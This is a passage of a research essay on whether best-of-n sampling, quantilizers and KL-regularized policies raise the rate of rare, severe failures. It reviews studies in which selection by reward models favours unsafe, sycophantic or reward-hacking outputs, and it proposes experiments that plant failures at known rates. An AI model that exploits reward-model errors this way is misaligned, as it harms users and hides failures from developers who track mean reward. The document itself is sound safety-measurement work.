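No published study appears to have measured how quantilizers, best-of-n samplers and KL-regularized models change the rate of a rare, severe failure. The closest study is *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* by Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026). They sampled 256 responses to each of 714 test prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests, and compared several selection methods on the same responses. A safety filter removed some responses, a reward model ranked the rest, and a separate classifier then labelled the chosen response as safe or unsafe.

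With a reward model called Beaver, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one draft to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. The responses, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were the same in both tests, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. In 11.7% of cases with 256 drafts, Beaver scored an unsafe response above every safe one that had passed the filter. Skywork did so in 5.3% of cases. In another 1.6% of cases, no safe response had passed the filter.

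Wachi and colleagues also tested a policy with a chi-squared penalty. With the Skywork reward model, it chose unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, more often than best-of-256 did. Staying closer to the base policy can therefore be less safe when the reward model ranks unsafe responses low.

The failures in this study were common from the start. The study also had only one best-of-256 winner per prompt, 714 in total, so at that setting it could not have ruled out a failure rate below 0.4%. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) used a deeper pool of 1,400 outputs to study how often best-of-n answers correctly. By the rule of three, a failure rarer than about one in 470 could still be absent from 1,400 outputs.

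Shapira and colleagues studied a different bad behaviour, agreeing with a user's false belief. For roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models gave agreeing responses a higher average score than correcting ones. As n increased, best-of-n made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others. However, average scores may be a poor guide to whether optimization makes rare failures more or less common. Shapira and colleagues show that, under strong optimization, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can reverse the direction predicted by the averages.

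*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual comparison of mean proxy and gold reward misses disagreements among the highest-scoring outputs, so it compares the whole reward distributions instead. This comparison can show that a proxy is unreliable for high-scoring outputs, but a tester would still have to label those outputs to find out whether they are dangerous.

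### The missing experiment

An experiment on rare failures could plant them at a known rate. For the appliance shop, the design might be as follows.

1. **Plant the failures.** Write a bank of 10,000 dangerous replies. With probability p, the base policy returns a reply from the bank, and otherwise it answers normally. Use values of p from one in 1,000 to one in a million.
2. **Vary their proxy rank.** In some runs, assign proxy scores so that the failures lie evenly over the ranking, in the top 1% or in the top 0.1%. In others, let a real reward model score them.
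3. **Label severity separately.** A reply counts as a severe failure if it comes from the bank or if a program finds that it recommends a recalled product. The gold reward model measures only ordinary quality.
4. **Match the methods.** Compare them at the same measured KL divergence. For example, n = 10, 100 and 1,000 correspond to about 1.4, 3.6 and 5.9 nats, and to quantilizers with q = 1/4, 1/37 and 1/368.
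5. **Report two curves.** Plot mean true reward and the failure rate against KL divergence, with a 95% upper limit on the failure rate at every point.

Planting makes very rare failures easy to study. The failure rate after optimization is p, which the tester sets, times the average density ratio of the planted replies. If the tester scored all 10,000 planted replies, the estimated rate for best-of-100 would have a standard error of about 7% of the rate, even if the replies were spread evenly over the ranking. This percentage would be the same whether p was one in 1,000 or one in a million. The tester would also need enough ordinary replies to locate the top percentiles accurately.

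Reward models understate how much worse a disastrous answer is than a poor one, so severity must be labeled separately. A planted reply also comes with a correct label, so a judge's false alarms cannot overwhelm the result. The trained model writes its own replies, so the program has to identify its failures by their content. Safe replies should mention product codes as often as dangerous ones do, or the reward model might respond to the codes instead of the danger.

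With a trained model, the developer would first fine-tune a base model on the mixture of normal and planted replies, then measure how often it fails, because it may not learn the intended rate exactly. Optimization can reward a planted failure only if the model produces it during the run. A run that generates 25,000 outputs would include about 25 failures at a rate of one in 1,000, but probably none at one in a million. Both cases are worth testing, since the model might learn to produce only the failures that were rewarded, or it might also learn unseen ones by generalizing from similar replies.

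The tester should match the quantilizer and best-of-n sampler to the trained model's measured KL divergence, and report the largest density ratio seen and the gain in mean true reward. Beirami and colleagues showed that the usual formula can overstate the divergence of best-of-n, so a comparison that relies on it may not match the methods at equal divergence. The gain in reward should be reported because a method that fails less often at the same divergence may also be less useful.

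The upper limits matter most when the tester finds no failures. If the failures were natural rather than planted, a million base outputs without a failure would only limit the rate for best-of-100 to three in 10,000, because undetected failures might be at the top of the ranking. A similar problem arises when the tester has found some failures, but none near the top. One solution is to divide the ranking into bands, find an upper limit on the failures in each band, and multiply it by the band's largest density ratio. The sum of these products is a valid limit if the bands' chances of error add up to 5%.

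For exact quantilizers and best-of-n samplers, the artificial proxy ranks in step 2 are mainly useful for checking that the estimates work, since the formulas already predict the answers. Where real reward models rank severe failures, and how far trained models depart from the exact solution, can't be calculated in advance and have to be measured. The results would be most relevant to safety if mean reward and the failure rate both rose, because a developer who looked only at the mean would keep optimizing.

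### A version for long tasks

The same formulas apply if an optimizer chooses between complete plans. The pool consists of complete simulated tasks, F is the percentile of a plan's total proxy reward, and a failure is any task with at least one severe event.

Reweighting is much less useful for an optimizer that chooses at every step. The weight of a task is then the product of the weights of its choices, so the average squared weight grows exponentially with the number of choices. With best-of-10, this average is at most 5.3 for one choice but about 16 million for ten. The tester would also need several alternative actions at each step to find the percentiles. It is easier to run the step-by-step optimizer in a simulation and count its failures.

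The simulated tasks should contain two kinds of planted failure:

- **Single-step failures.** Each step of a 50-step task has a one-in-10,000 chance of a severe failure. The base policy then fails in about 0.5% of tasks, and 20,000 tasks should contain about 100 with a failure.
- **Coordinated failures.** A failure requires three bad choices, each with a probability of one in ten once the previous one has happened. The base policy completes the sequence once in 1,000 tasks. If the proxy ranks the bad choices highest, best-of-10 over whole plans raises this to about 1%, and best-of-10 at each choice raises it to about 28%.

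A tester could use simulations of this size to check whether the predictions hold for real agents, whose steps are not independent. For rarer coordinated failures, the tester could use splitting, with the first bad choice as the first stage.

For each method and task length, the researchers should report failures per step, the share of tasks with any failure, and the average number of failures in an affected task. They should also measure the failure rate separately for steps that follow an earlier mistake. Confidence limits should treat the task as the unit, because 100 failures in one task are much weaker evidence than one failure in each of 100 tasks. The researchers should report KL divergence as a total for the task. They must also seal the simulation off from real systems, since agents in earlier tests reached the real internet by accident.

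*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does part of this with a simulated robot arm. The robot's policy proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier predicts what each would do and scores it for safety and progress, and the robot carries out five steps of the best one before choosing again. An episode has at most 200 steps, or 40 choices. The researchers planted errors in the verifier rather than failures in the policy.

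One analysis used a rule that chose only actions the verifier predicted to be safe. Across 400 episodes, the number of choices that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. Those episodes contained at most 16,000 choices, so at least 1% of choices were unsafe with 75 candidates. No rule based on the same verifier's predictions could have filtered these actions out.

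Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of verifier error, however, the share of whole episodes with a safety violation fell slightly, from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. A perfect verifier would have reduced it to 4.5%. The two analyses don't conflict, because they cover different tasks and selection rules, but a report with only one of them would be incomplete.

Some individual tasks got worse. When the robot had to place a banana, violations rose from 40% of episodes to 80% as the number of candidates grew from 5 to 50, although the robot completed the task every time. Average task completion would not have revealed this. But each figure comes from ten episodes, and Khattar and colleagues selected this task because it showed a strong effect. Even 600 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of 0.5%, so this study, too, measures common failures rather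 than rare ones.

### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

The main objection to these designs is that a planted failure may not behave like a natural one. A planted reply taken from a bank may have an unusual style that a reward model likes or dislikes for reasons unrelated to danger. A failure learned from a few thousand examples may also be easier to trigger, steer or remove than one that arose from ordinary training. No published study seems to have tested whether mild optimization amplifies planted and natural failures equally.

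Results from Wachi and colleagues partly support this objection. In a toy problem, they made 1% of outputs unsafe and gave the proxy scores of those outputs five times as much random error as the scores of safe outputs. With 8,192 candidates, best-of-n chose an unsafe output more than 99.9% of the time. With real responses and up to 256 candidates, unsafe choices increased by about half under one reward model and became less common under the other. The toy problem shows that severe amplification is possible, but the amount depends on the error the researchers chose.

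A tester can still use planted failures to measure how each method responds when failures have a given base rate and a given place in the proxy ranking. To apply the result to a real system, the tester has to find out where that system's natural failures rank. This takes far fewer examples than estimating a tiny probability. With 100 natural failures, for instance, a tester could tell whether most lie in the top 1%. The examples must be representative, though, and failures from a steered model may rank differently from those the base policy produces by itself.

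Researchers could also use natural behaviours whose base rates they already know. The billion labelled responses that Xun and colleagues released include about 500 or more examples of even the rarest behaviour in their benchmark. A tester could score those examples with a reward model, score a million ordinary responses to the same prompt to find the examples' percentiles, and calculate the behaviour's rate under best-of-100. With 500 examples, the standard error would be about 5% if they were all in the top 1% and about 32% if they were spread evenly. This experiment requires no new sampling and would show how mild optimization changes the frequency of rare natural behaviour. But behaviours such as swearing are not severe, so it would not show whether reward models rank dangerous outputs in the same way.
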